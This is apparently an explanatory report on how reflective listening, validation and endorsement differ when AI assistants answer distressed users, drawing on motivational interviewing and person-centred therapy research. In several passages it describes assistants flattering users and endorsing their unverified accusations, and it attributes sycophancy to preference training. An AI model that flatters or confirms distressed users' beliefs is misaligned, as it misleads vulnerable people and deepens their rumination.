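# When reflective listening helps and when mirroring deepens distress in AI conversations

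## What a reflection is, and how it differs from agreement

In reflective listening, the listener says back what the speaker seems to mean or feel. Each such reply is called a reflection and is phrased as a statement, not a question. Counsellors learn the technique early in their training, and general AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now often respond to people in distress in much the same way. A good reflection can help people recognize what they think and work out what to do about it, but a reply that looks very similar can keep them dwelling on the problem or make a mistaken and painful belief seem confirmed by someone else.

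### Five replies to one message

Suppose someone types to an assistant: "My sister didn't call on my birthday. She has never cared about me." The first sentence reports an event. The second is an appraisal, meaning a person's interpretation of what caused an event, who is to blame and what it means for them. The person doesn't name a feeling. Most listeners would guess hurt, though anger or embarrassment would also fit.

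| Reply | What it returns | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple reflection:** "Your sister didn't call on your birthday, and it seems to you that she has never cared." | The event and the appraisal, marked as the person's own | Nothing | What the person feels, and whether the appraisal is right |
| **Complex reflection:** "You were hoping she would remember, and it hurt when the day went by." | The event | A hope and a hurt that the person did not mention | Whether the guess is right, and why the sister didn't call |
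| **Validation:** "It makes sense to feel hurt when your birthday goes by without a call from her." | The event and the likely feeling | The view that the feeling is understandable | What the silence says about the sister |
| **Endorsement:** "Someone who cared would have called. She has shown you who she is." | The appraisal, as fact | The listener's agreement, and a general rule to back it up | Almost nothing |
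| **Reframing:** "One missed call might have another explanation. Have there been times when she did show up for you?" | The event | The possibility of a different reading | Which reading is right |

Only the first two replies are reflections. A simple reflection restates what the person said, while a complex reflection adds a meaning, feeling or link that the person left unsaid. A complex reflection is therefore always a guess, which the person can correct ("I'm not hurt, I'm furious"). Some wrong guesses are harder to catch, such as "You're finally seeing what she's like", which has the form of a complex reflection but judges the sister more harshly than the person did.

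The simple reflection depends on the words "It seems to you that", which mark the belief as the person's own. Without them, the reply becomes "She has never cared about you", and in text, with no tone of voice to soften it, that reads as the assistant's opinion.

Validation means telling someone that their feeling is understandable, which does not require agreeing with their appraisal. Endorsement means agreeing with the appraisal, or with the person's moral judgement of someone else. Reframing, which psychologists also call reappraisal, means offering or drawing out another interpretation, which can change the feeling. Someone who learns that the sister spent the day in hospital may stop feeling hurt and start to worry. But reframing too early can sound like taking the sister's side.

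### Mirroring, rumination and co-rumination

Mirroring means returning a person's feeling, intensity or interpretation without adding to it or questioning it. An assistant that answered the message with "Not even on your birthday! She has never cared about you" would be mirroring all three. A simple reflection also adds nothing, so a single reply may not show which of the two a listener is doing. The difference shows over several turns. A counsellor who opens with a simple reflection normally moves on, for example by guessing at the feeling or asking what the person wants to do, while a listener who only mirrors keeps returning what the person says at the same intensity.

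Now suppose the person closes the laptop and lies awake, wondering why their sister has never cared and what it is about them. They remember the graduation she left early and the Christmas when she hardly spoke. The next evening they have the same thoughts again, and they have neither called her nor decided not to. This is rumination, which is repetitive, passive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its consequences. It tends to prolong a low mood.

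In this report, co-rumination means that two parties repeatedly go over the same problem and negative feelings without moving towards a new view or an action. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term in 2002, in research on friendships among children and adolescents. For example, a friend hears the story, remembers that the sister forgot last year too, asks exactly what she said at Christmas, and agrees that it all fits. Every remark may be kind. An assistant can respond as the friend does at any hour, for as long as the user keeps talking about the subject.

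### Accepting the feeling without accepting the interpretation

A listener can accept a feeling without accepting the interpretation that produced it, because the two depend on different facts. If the person is hurt, the hurt is real whatever the sister was doing that day. "She has never cared about me" is a claim about another person's mind over many years, and it may be false. The assistant can truthfully call the hurt understandable, but it has heard only one side of the story, in two sentences, and has no basis for confirming the claim about the sister.

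Replies from a current model suggest that comfort and agreement do not always occur together in practice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each one once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two LLM judges (language models that score another model's replies against a written rubric) then rated 8,930 of the replies for nine behaviours. A factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, sorted the nine behaviours into three groups.

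The first group, Soothe, includes validation, which the rubric defines much as above, along with calming the person and affirming their worth. The second, Reframe, covers offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction as a normal one and gently challenging the person's moral view. The third, Endorse, separates two easily confused kinds of agreement, about causes ("She didn't call because she doesn't care") and about morals ("She is a selfish person"). It also includes replies that heighten emotion.

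Chi and colleagues found almost no relation between how comforting a reply was (Soothe) and whether it agreed with the person's account (Endorse). The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Soothe had a correlation of 0.31 with Reframe, so more comforting replies were, if anything, more likely to offer another view.

All the replies in the study came from one model, and each was the first reply to a post. The rubric has no category for a plain reflection, so the scores don't show how often the model simply restated the post. Co-rumination takes many turns to develop, and researchers usually need a simulated user to look for it, meaning a second language model that plays the person in distress.

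The distinction is also hard to keep in practice. "It makes sense to feel hurt" accepts a feeling. "It makes sense to feel hurt when your own sister doesn't care about you" is just as warm, but it also agrees that the sister doesn't care. A person may hear even a carefully worded validation as "you're right about her", because feelings and appraisals come together and few people in distress separate them.

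Appraisals are sometimes correct. The sister may in fact have been cold for twenty years, and someone describing abuse by a partner needs a listener who will say that it is abuse. An assistant that treated every accusation as merely one way of seeing things would fail that person badly. An assistant can agree as well as reflect, but agreeing is a separate decision that needs grounds beyond the person's distress.

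### From Rogers to ELIZA to current assistants

Reflection goes back to Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed person-centred therapy from the 1940s onwards. Rogers held that the therapist's empathy, acceptance and genuineness produce change. Reflections were a way for the therapist to show the client that they had understood, and to check whether they had. In the 1980s William Miller, later joined by Stephen Rollnick, built reflection into motivational interviewing (MI), a method that helps people who are ambivalent about a change to voice their own reasons for it. MI counsellors listen for change talk (what a client says in favour of the change) and reflect it more readily than sustain talk (what the client says in favour of staying the same).

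In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated this technique by playing a therapist in Rogers's style. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world. ELIZA searched each typed line for keywords, swapped the pronouns so that "my" became "your" and "me" became "you", and fitted the result into a template. When a user typed that her mother took care of her, the program responded with a question about who else in her family took care of her.

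The same rule turns "My sister never cared about me" into "Who else in your family never cared about you?" This is a question, so it is not strictly a reflection, and it assumes the accusation is true. ELIZA had no representation of sisters or of caring, so it could not evaluate the claim. Turning the speaker's words around was enough to make it sound attentive, but it also repeated the speaker's judgment of the sister.

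Current assistants get their conversational style from training and instructions. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing (pretraining), then train it further towards the replies that human or AI raters prefer (preference training). The company that offers the assistant usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. When raters prefer replies that agree with them, preference training can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

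### How many people use assistants for emotional support

Estimates published in 2026 range from about a tenth of adults to nearly two-thirds, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the plainest question, in the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, asked about looking up mental health information and about talking through personal concerns. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers younger people, and Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed British adults for *Large Language Models in the UK*. The two highest-profile totals, from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) and a survey by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos, are based on much broader questions. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported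 the AXA and Ipsos survey for Euronews in *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*.

| Survey | Respondents | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of adults; 20% of chatbot users |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | Using AI in the past year for mental health information or advice | 16% |
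| KFF | The same adults | Using it to talk through personal mental health concerns, as with a companion | 9% |
| RAND | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in the US, November 2025 | Using chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Enock and Margetts | At-least-weekly users among 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Using chatbots for personal and emotional support, such as relationship problems or important decisions | 31%, at least occasionally |
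| Elon University | US adults who use the internet, May 2026 | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months, one of which was entertainment | 27% |
| Iraola Iribarren | 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries, January to February 2026 | Using AI tools for mental health-related questions | 63% |

The best single figure for American adults is one in ten, or more than 25 million people. The broader surveys are consistent with this when limited to a narrower question. Half of the people in Elon University's 27% agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which is 13 or 14% of adults online. The 63% from AXA and Ipsos would include anyone who had looked up a symptom of anxiety. The British figure describes keen users, since Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel in which 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that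 they cite.

Young people are more likely to use AI for mental health support, and people who are struggling seem to be too. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had turned to AI for mental health information or advice, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress used these tools for help.

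RAND's figure for adolescents and young adults was 13.1% a year earlier, and it now roughly equals the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. Of the young people who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody. When an assistant agrees that a user's sister never cared, there may be no one else who knows about the conversation and could suggest otherwise.

Users' own ratings don't show whether the help was good, either. In RAND's survey, 92% of these young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. Some adults notice the problem. In Elon University's survey, 55% of personal users said that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

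## Choosing what to reflect: motivational interviewing

Someone who is thinking about drinking less usually mentions both reasons to cut down and reasons to carry on. A counsellor can't say all of it back, so each reflection covers only part of what the person said. In motivational interviewing (MI), the counsellor chooses that part deliberately, which gives the conversation a direction. Rogers preferred to let the client set the direction.

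The reasoning is that people tend to believe what they hear themselves say, which *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (2014), a research review, describes as central to MI. A person who spends half an hour explaining why they need a drink may leave more convinced that they do. Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, proposed that MI has two active parts, empathy and the selective encouragement of change talk. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a guide from the US federal agency for substance use and mental health, treats resistance as an expression of ambivalence rather than a trait of the client. A counsellor who hears "I'm not an alcoholic" therefore has no reason to argue, since arguing would only prompt the client to make the case again.

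### Working through one message

Suppose someone says, "I know I'm drinking too much. I was foggy at work twice last week. But a few glasses of wine are the only thing that lets me switch off, and it's not as if I'm an alcoholic."

The counsellor first has to hear both sides. Here the first two sentences are change talk and the rest is sustain talk, but change talk is often much fainter than this. Teaching slides from UMass Chan Medical School (2025) give the example of a patient who doesn't want to be at the clinic, came only because a daughter asked, and wants to get it over with. One suggested reflection is that the patient isn't sure about being there. Another is that the daughter's opinion matters enough for the patient to give it a try. Both are fair readings of the remark, but the second includes a reason for staying that the patient had barely expressed.

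The counsellor then chooses which side to reflect, usually the change talk, though they may begin with the sustain talk if the person seems to expect a lecture. Next, the counsellor decides how much to add. A complex reflection, such as "It's starting to affect something you care about", gives the person more to respond to than a simple one, such as "You were foggy at work twice last week".

The counsellor can also adjust the strength of a reflection. Understating a worry ("It bothers you a little") leaves room for the person to say that it bothers them a lot. An amplified reflection, which overstates the person's sustain talk, can make them argue the other side. In an example from UNC's *Motivational Interviewing Workshop* (2018), a client says that he came because his girlfriend made him. The helper replies that this is the only reason he is there, which gives him cause to mention any other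 reason he has.

This happened in a session transcribed for *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020). A patient with a psychotic illness recalled stopping his tablets because he felt fine. The therapist added, as if speaking for him, "I'm cured." The patient objected that the medication was what made him feel fine. An amplified reflection needs a completely straight delivery, because a hint of sarcasm turns it into mockery. That makes it risky in text, where the reader has to guess the tone.

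If both sides seem important, the counsellor can use a double-sided reflection: "Wine is how you switch off in the evening, and it's starting to show at work." University of New England's *Motivational Interviewing Techniques* explains that the second half can come from something the person said earlier. Counsellors usually put the change talk last, since people tend to pick up from whatever they heard most recently. Counsellors also tend to join the halves with "and", because "but" sounds like a rebuttal. In a study by Dobber and colleagues, a therapist acknowledged a patient's worry about long-term side effects, then her view that medication protected her. The patient replied, "Apparently, I do need medication after all", and then added, "I think."

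Finally, the counsellor summarises. A handout from the University of Wisconsin-Stevens Point recommends that the last summary gather all the change talk, check it with the client and end with an open question. For the drinker, this might be: "You've noticed the fog at work, and you'd like evenings that don't depend on wine. What would you like to do about it?" It helps to be brief. When one therapist listed everything that kept a patient stable, from medication to daily routine, the patient said only "Yes." Dobber and colleagues suspected that presenting these points as a summary had weakened their effect.

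### Two accurate replies, two conversations

Two hypothetical counsellors answer the message about wine. The first reflects the change talk by saying, "You've noticed it following you into work." The person replies that on Thursday they read the same email four times, and that their manager asked whether they were all right. The counsellor says, "And you don't want people there to start wondering." The person agrees, and says perhaps they could at least stop drinking on weeknights.

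The second counsellor reflects the sustain talk by saying, "Those evenings are the only time you get to switch off." The person, who has two children and a boss who texts at nine at night, says, "Exactly." The counsellor says, "It's what gets you through the week." The person agrees, adds that everyone they know has a drink in the evening, and can't see what they would do instead.

Neither counsellor gave advice or said anything untrue, and the second may well have seemed more sympathetic. The line about switching off also expresses most of the emotion in the message, so a listener who habitually reflects the strongest feeling would probably choose it. By the end of the second conversation, the person has made a fuller case for drinking than they started with, and the counsellor has not questioned any of it.

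I invented both continuations to show the technique. Whether real clients respond in this way is something that researchers can count.

### What patients said next

Dobber and colleagues did that count in 66 recorded sessions with 14 Dutch patients who had schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. All 14 had recently relapsed after not taking their antipsychotic medication as prescribed. The sessions came from a trial of MI to help them keep taking it. The five therapists were new to MI and had 32 hours of training.

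Two coders split the transcripts into 6,474 therapist statements and 6,269 patient statements. They gave each therapist statement one of 20 codes, such as question, reflection, affirmation or warning. Patient statements had ten codes, including desire, ability, reasons and commitment, which the researchers grouped into change talk, sustain talk and neutral. The coding also showed whether each question or reflection pointed towards taking medication, away from it, both or neither. Software then calculated how often each kind of patient statement immediately followed each kind of therapist statement.

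| What the therapist had just said | Change talk came next | Sustain talk came next | Neutral statement came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection towards taking medication | 74% | 2% | 24% |
| Question towards taking medication | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| Reflection of both sides | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Question about both sides | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| Reflection away from taking medication | 5% | 67% | 29% |
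| Question away from taking medication | 8% | 58% | 35% |
| Neutral reflection | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Neutral question | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| Affirming, supporting, asking permission or stressing the patient's control | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Confronting, directing, warning, or giving an opinion or unrequested advice | 7% | 4% | 90% |

After a reflection that favoured medication, change talk followed about three times in four. After a reflection that went against medication, change talk followed one time in twenty and sustain talk two times in three. Questions and reflections that pointed the same way had similar results, so the direction of the therapist's statement made far more difference than its form. Double-sided reflections were followed by change talk and sustain talk about equally often. The figures don't show which double-sided reflections ended on the change side, so they can't confirm the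 advice about which side to put last.

The last two rows are more surprising because patients responded to affirmation and support with neutral statements nine times in ten, as often as they did to warnings and confrontation. Encouragement may have other uses, but in these sessions it rarely led patients straight into talking about change. Some therapists also asked patients to list the pros and cons of medication. This helped when the therapist listened well and developed the pros, but it often produced a lot of sustain talk.

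These percentages don't prove that the therapist's choice of reflection caused the patient's next statement. Therapists reflect what the patient has just said, so a patient who is already describing how medication helps will tend to hear a reflection about its benefits, and would probably have continued on that subject anyway. Some of the gap between 74% and 5% must come from what the patient was already saying, which the table doesn't account for.

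Some change talk also means very little. One therapist asked a patient, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" A patient might say yes without feeling any more inclined to take them. Therapists in the study deliberately tried to elicit change talk 61 times and succeeded 60 times, but the researchers saw signs only 12 times that patients were arguing themselves into change as a result. The researchers did not test whether any of this led patients to take their medication, and they say they established only the order of events.

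A stronger test would randomly assign which side of a mixed statement the counsellor reflects. A text-based assistant would suit this experiment because it can reflect either side of the same message.

### From talk in the session to behaviour afterwards

Most research on how MI works looks for a causal chain in which the counsellor's skills affect what the client says, and the client's words predict what the client later does. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) combined 12 studies of this chain, covering 1,004 people. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) expanded this to 36 studies and 3,025 people. Most of the studies concerned alcohol or other drugs. The figures below are correlations, and all are statistically significant unless marked otherwise.

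| Link in the chain | Magill and colleagues, 2014 | Magill and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| More MI skills, more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| More MI skills, more sustain talk | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| More change talk, better outcome | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| More sustain talk, worse outcome | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Balance of talk towards change, better outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |

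Counsellors' use of MI skills went with more client talk both for and against change, partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. In the 2014 analysis, the correlation between skills and change talk was 0.52 in studies that compared totals for whole sessions, but only 0.09 in those that tracked which statement came first. The 0.09 correlation is far weaker than the pattern in the medication sessions, probably because the "MI skills" measure counts all reflections alike, whether they reflect reasons for drinking or reasons to stop.

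Sustain talk predicted worse outcomes in both analyses, but the amount of change talk did not predict whether people changed. This may be because change talk is easy to produce for a counsellor who plainly wants to hear it, whereas someone who tells a counsellor that they don't want to stop, or can't, probably means it. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents that fits this. Statements about not wanting or not being able to change came up less than once every five minutes, but they strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Statements of commitment to change did not predict outcomes.

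Romano and Peters (2016), in *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing*, reviewed 37 studies and reached a more positive conclusion, that talk in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. The 2018 analysis is the better guide on this point because it used the underlying data for 34 of its 36 samples, and so depended much less on the results that earlier teams had chosen to publish. Totals may still hide useful differences, since Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, found that some types of change talk and sustain talk predicted outcomes better than others.

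None of these relationships is strong. A correlation of 0.19 means sustain talk accounts for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes. Sustain talk may also be a symptom rather than a cause, since people who least intend to change will naturally argue more against it. Exploring both sides is part of the method, so Magill and colleagues don't advise counsellors to avoid sustain talk. They suggest asking whether the client's ambivalence was only explored or also resolved.

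The 2018 analysis also found little evidence that more complex reflections are better. Counsellors who made a larger share of their reflections complex heard a slightly larger share of change talk, but the correlation was just 0.05. The ratio of reflections to questions was not significantly related to change talk. The counsellor's empathy did not predict outcomes either, but nearly all the counsellors in these trials were rated as empathic, so there was little variation to study.

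Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, used data from a trial in Goa, India, to follow the chain in time order. They examined 50 men who had received an MI-based programme for harmful drinking from counsellors with no earlier experience of mental health work. One group of raters scored the counsellors' skill in the first session, and another counted change talk and sustain talk (which the paper calls "counter-change talk") in the second. Interviewers measured drinking three months after the men enrolled.

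Men who voiced less sustain talk in the second session later drank less. Change talk again did not predict drinking. It was also unrelated to sustain talk, so men who gave many reasons to change did not necessarily give fewer reasons not to. Singla and colleagues also concluded that counsellors with better general skills, such as warmth and collaboration, reduced drinking by reducing sustain talk. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because the link between those skills and sustain talk was not significant on its own, the study used a lenient threshold for significance, and it included nobody from the trial's comparison group.

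In *Under what conditions?*, Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013) analysed 174 short sessions with Swiss men of about 20 who drank heavily but had not sought treatment. They scored how strongly the men spoke in favour of change (change talk), whereas most studies only count such statements. Stronger change talk predicted less drinking three months later, but the full chain from the counsellor's skill through change talk to drinking held only when the counsellor was experienced in MI and the client's alcohol problems were more severe. The researchers suggest that MI may not suit people who drink at lower risk and haven't asked for help.

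The most relevant comparison for text-based assistants is *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* (Llanes, Amastae and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 150 students who were ambivalent about their cannabis use to talk with a human interviewer either in person or by instant messaging. Students said less when typing, but after adjusting for that, the amounts of change talk and sustain talk did not differ significantly between the two formats. Change talk in the typed interviews did not predict cannabis use two months later. In person, stronger change talk was associated with less use, though not significantly. An assistant should therefore be cautious about treating a typed "I really need to cut down" as a sign that the person will cut down.

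MI as a whole treatment has modest benefits. Llanes and colleagues cite an analysis of 119 studies in which it outperformed other interventions by 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (2026) still describes its effects on substance use as small to moderate, and variable. Researchers have delivered MI partly or wholly through technology, including chatbots, in more than 40 studies.

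### When there is no change to favour

MI is meant for people who are unsure about changing a behaviour, but many messages to an assistant aren't about a behaviour. Someone might write, "My father died in March and I still put out two cups in the morning." The person hasn't suggested that anything should change. A listener trained to look for change talk might reply, "Part of you is ready to move on." The person didn't say that and could easily find it hurtful.

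Only some fears involve a decision. A person waiting for a biopsy result can do nothing to change it. But a person who keeps postponing the biopsy out of fear is ambivalent about a behaviour, and a counsellor could use motivational interviewing much as they would with someone ambivalent about drinking, by reflecting both the wish to know and the dread of finding out.

Hopelessness is harder, because it resembles sustain talk. When someone says "Nothing is ever going to get better", a counsellor looking for the other side may suggest that they must have some hope left, since they are still talking. If that guess is wrong, the person learns that the counsellor can't bear to hear them. An amplified reflection such as "So there's nothing worth staying for" would be worse, because it depends on the person having another side to argue from, and someone thinking about suicide may agree with it.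 That person needs direct questions about their safety.

The choice of what to reflect probably matters in conversations about distress too, because these messages usually contain several things a listener could reflect. If the person whose sister didn't call also writes "I miss her", an assistant can reflect that feeling or the belief that the sister never cared. If the pattern in the medication sessions holds here, the person is likely to say more about whichever one the assistant picks. An assistant that always reflects the harshest statement is influencing the conversation, even if its developers think of it as neutral.

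It is much less clear which statement the assistant should favour. MI counsellors can favour one side because there is an agreed goal, such as drinking less. Without one, steering is harder to justify. Llanes and colleagues told their interviewers not to guide students towards using less cannabis, given the trend towards legalisation, and to explore the benefits and drawbacks of use equally. An assistant is in a similar position when someone is torn about whether to phone their sister. It can't tell from a few messages whether they would be better off closer to her or further away. It can help them work out what they want, but it has no good reason to favour an answer.

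The counsellors in the Goa research also delivered a programme for depression. Among 50 of its patients, those who did more healthy activities and met more of their goals between sessions had lower depression scores afterwards. Singla and colleagues did not count change talk or sustain talk in that group, so their results can't show whether a depressed person who spends a session voicing their bleakest thoughts does worse later, as the men who argued for drinking did.

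## Reflecting feelings: person-centred therapy and validation

Carl Rogers thought therapy could do without an agreed goal, because people who felt accepted and accurately understood would find their own direction. In a 1957 article he proposed six conditions, none of them a technique, that he considered necessary and sufficient for therapy to change someone.

Rogers (1959), in *The Theory of Psychotherapy*, restated the conditions two years later. Two people are in contact. One of them, the client, is vulnerable or anxious because of incongruence, a mismatch between what they experience and how they see themselves. The therapist is congruent, or genuine in the relationship. The therapist also feels unconditional positive regard, an acceptance that doesn't depend on what the client reveals, and understands how things look from the client's point of view. Lastly, the client notices at least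 some of this acceptance and understanding, so the therapist has to show them as well as have them.

### Why being understood might change someone

Suppose a man who looks after his ill mother thinks of himself as a devoted son, but sometimes wishes it were all over. The wish doesn't fit his picture of himself, so he blames it on tiredness or pushes it away, and feels tense without knowing why. In Rogers's theory, people learn early that others disapprove of them for having certain feelings, and they go on judging themselves by the same standard.

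If a friend tells the man that he can't really mean it, he has to defend himself. But if a listener says, "Part of you wishes it were over", and clearly thinks no less of him, he can look at the wish instead of defending himself. He can then perhaps come to a view of himself that includes it, as someone who loves his mother and is worn out. *Rogers*, a textbook chapter from Bay Path University, describes this as the client reorganising their sense of self.

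Rogers accepted clients' feelings, but not everything they might do. In a 1946 paper republished by Classics in the History of Psychology, he explained that a child in therapy is free to feel like breaking a window but may not break one.

Rogers's theory concerns feelings that people have trouble admitting to themselves. The person whose sister didn't call said in their first message that she never cared. They may find it harder to admit that they miss her. The theory gives a listener good reason to reflect that feeling, but much less reason to expect that repeating the belief about the sister will help.

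### Reflection as a check on understanding

Many people who studied Rogers's method learned only to repeat the client's words with "You feel" in front. Rogers had already written in 1957 that reflecting feelings was not essential to therapy, and was useful only as a way to convey empathy and acceptance. In a 1975 essay, *Empathic: An Unappreciated Way of Being*, he recalled that the attention to technique had so distorted his approach that for years he said little about empathic listening. In a short 1986 article, he explained that he was trying to check whether he had understood the client correctly, not to reflect feelings, and suggested calling such replies "Testing Understandings" instead.

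On this view the client's answer matters as much as the reflection. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) describe a similar process, drawing partly on 21 studies that examined recorded therapy almost word by word. The client talks about something distressing, the therapist offers a reflection, and the client confirms or corrects it. In one session a therapist guessed wrongly at how a client, Paula, was criticising herself. Paula stayed silent, sighed heavily, paused for almost nine seconds and then said no. A therapist who had noticed the silence and the sigh could have withdrawn the guess before Paula had to reject it.

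A text-based assistant can't hear a user sigh at a reflection that is slightly wrong. The user may just carry on with the story, or accept the assistant's wording because it sounds better than their own. Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to be more tentative the further a reflection goes beyond what the client has said, and an assistant has even more reason to do so.

They also advise therapists to match the intensity with which the client speaks. This advice needs care because the studies behind it counted a reflection as successful when the client agreed with it and the therapy moved on. Agreement shows that the listener has understood, but not that the reflection helped. For example, the drinker also said "Exactly" when the counsellor kept reflecting reasons for drinking wine.

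### Rogers's own responses were selective

If therapists follow the client without steering, their warmth and empathy should not depend on what the client talks about. Charles Truax, a former colleague of Rogers, tested this in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), using excerpts from one of Rogers's long, successful cases. Raters scored Rogers's empathy, warmth and directiveness, as well as nine kinds of client behaviour, including the client's insight and how closely the client's way of speaking resembled Rogers's.

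For five of the nine, Rogers's manner varied with what the client did. For example, he tended to respond with more warmth or empathy when the client showed insight. Most of the behaviours he favoured became more common during therapy, while most of the others did not.

Truax concluded that Rogers was unintentionally rewarding some kinds of talk. One case can't establish that, and the client may have influenced Rogers instead, since a client who speaks with insight is easier to understand and probably easier to warm to. But the result contradicts the idea that a skilled, sincere therapist who follows the client's lead responds to everything equally. It also fits the Dutch medication sessions, where patients usually continued in the direction of the therapist's last reflection.

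Developers can ask the same question about an assistant by checking what makes its replies warmer. If it answers an ordinary complaint in one line but a despairing message with three tender paragraphs, a lonely user could learn that expressing despair gets a better response, even though nobody intended this.

### Does empathy lead to better outcomes?

Clients of more empathic therapists tend to have better outcomes. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) had earlier found a correlation of 0.31 in 59 samples. By the later figure, empathy accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, which is substantial for a single feature of therapy, although results varied considerably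 between studies.

This doesn't prove that empathy causes recovery. Clients who are already improving may look back on their therapist as more understanding. Clients who are less ill, or better at explaining themselves, may recover more easily and also be easier to empathise with. Truax's analysis suggests that clients who are making progress draw more warmth from their therapist. When clients rate both the therapist's empathy and their own recovery, a good mood can raise both scores.

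Ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed, whether by clients, observers or therapists themselves, predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. This is consistent with Rogers's condition that the client must perceive the understanding. It is less reassuring for anyone building an assistant, because fluent text can give the impression of understanding even when it is wrong.

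The evidence for reflections themselves is much weaker. In their 2023 review, Elliott and colleagues combined results from 43 samples with 2,710 clients, comparing how often therapists used reflections with how well clients did. The correlation was about 0.02 overall and 0.03 for outcomes after therapy, both close to zero. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Correlations were somewhat higher for reflections of change talk (0.12) and summaries (0.15), but neither was statistically significant.

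The analysis found that using more reflections didn't reliably correlate with better results. It doesn't rule out a benefit from good reflections, because almost all the studies counted reflections without judging whether they were accurate or well timed. Therapists might also reflect more when a client is stuck, which could hide a benefit. Where a study reported only that a result was not significant, the analysis used a correlation of zero, which pulls the average towards zero.

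Elliott and colleagues found four smaller studies that examined clients' experiences in depth. In three of them, reflections were associated with greater self-understanding. Elliott and colleagues therefore recommend reflections particularly for clients who are confused or unsure about what they feel. An assistant may help someone who writes "I don't know why this bothers me so much" by suggesting a feeling for them to consider and, if needed, correct. Someone who has clearly described the same feeling for six messages has less to gain from another reflection.

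### Person-centred therapy compared with CBT

The largest trial of person-centred experiential therapy, known as PRaCTICED, took place in Sheffield, within the English health service's national programme for depression and anxiety. Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of person-centred experiential therapy vs. cognitive behavioural therapy*, randomly assigned 510 adults with moderate or severe depression to up to 20 sessions of either person-centred experiential therapy or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test their beliefs and change what they do. The trial excluded people at elevated risk of suicide.

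The main measure was the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher scores mean more severe depression. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept person-centred therapy as no worse than CBT if they could rule out a two-point advantage for CBT.

| Time since random assignment | Patients in the main analysis | Difference in PHQ-9 score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
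| 6 months | 401 | 0.35 points in favour of person-centred therapy | 1.53 in its favour to 0.84 in favour of CBT |
| 12 months | 319 | 1.73 points in favour of CBT | 0.26 to 3.19 in favour of CBT |

Person-centred therapy therefore passed the test at six months but not at twelve. CBT's advantage at twelve months appeared mainly among severely depressed patients who had attended at least four sessions. Scores in both groups had fallen by about six points at six months, but without an untreated group, the trial can't show how much of that fall the therapies caused.

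The two results deserve different amounts of confidence. Patients waited about three months on average for their first session, so the six-month scores came only about three months into treatment. By twelve months more than a third of the patients were missing from the analysis, and other measures, including anxiety and everyday functioning, showed no significant difference in the main analysis. CBT may last better because it gives people methods they can use after therapy ends, but the trial did not test this. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, which represents counsellors, funded the study but had no part in running or analysing it.

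The counsellors also did more than reflect feelings. Barkham and colleagues describe person-centred experiential therapy as more active than Rogers's classical form, with the counsellor guiding clients in working through their emotions. The early parity with CBT is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can help people by only reflecting what they feel.

### Supportive listening without a method

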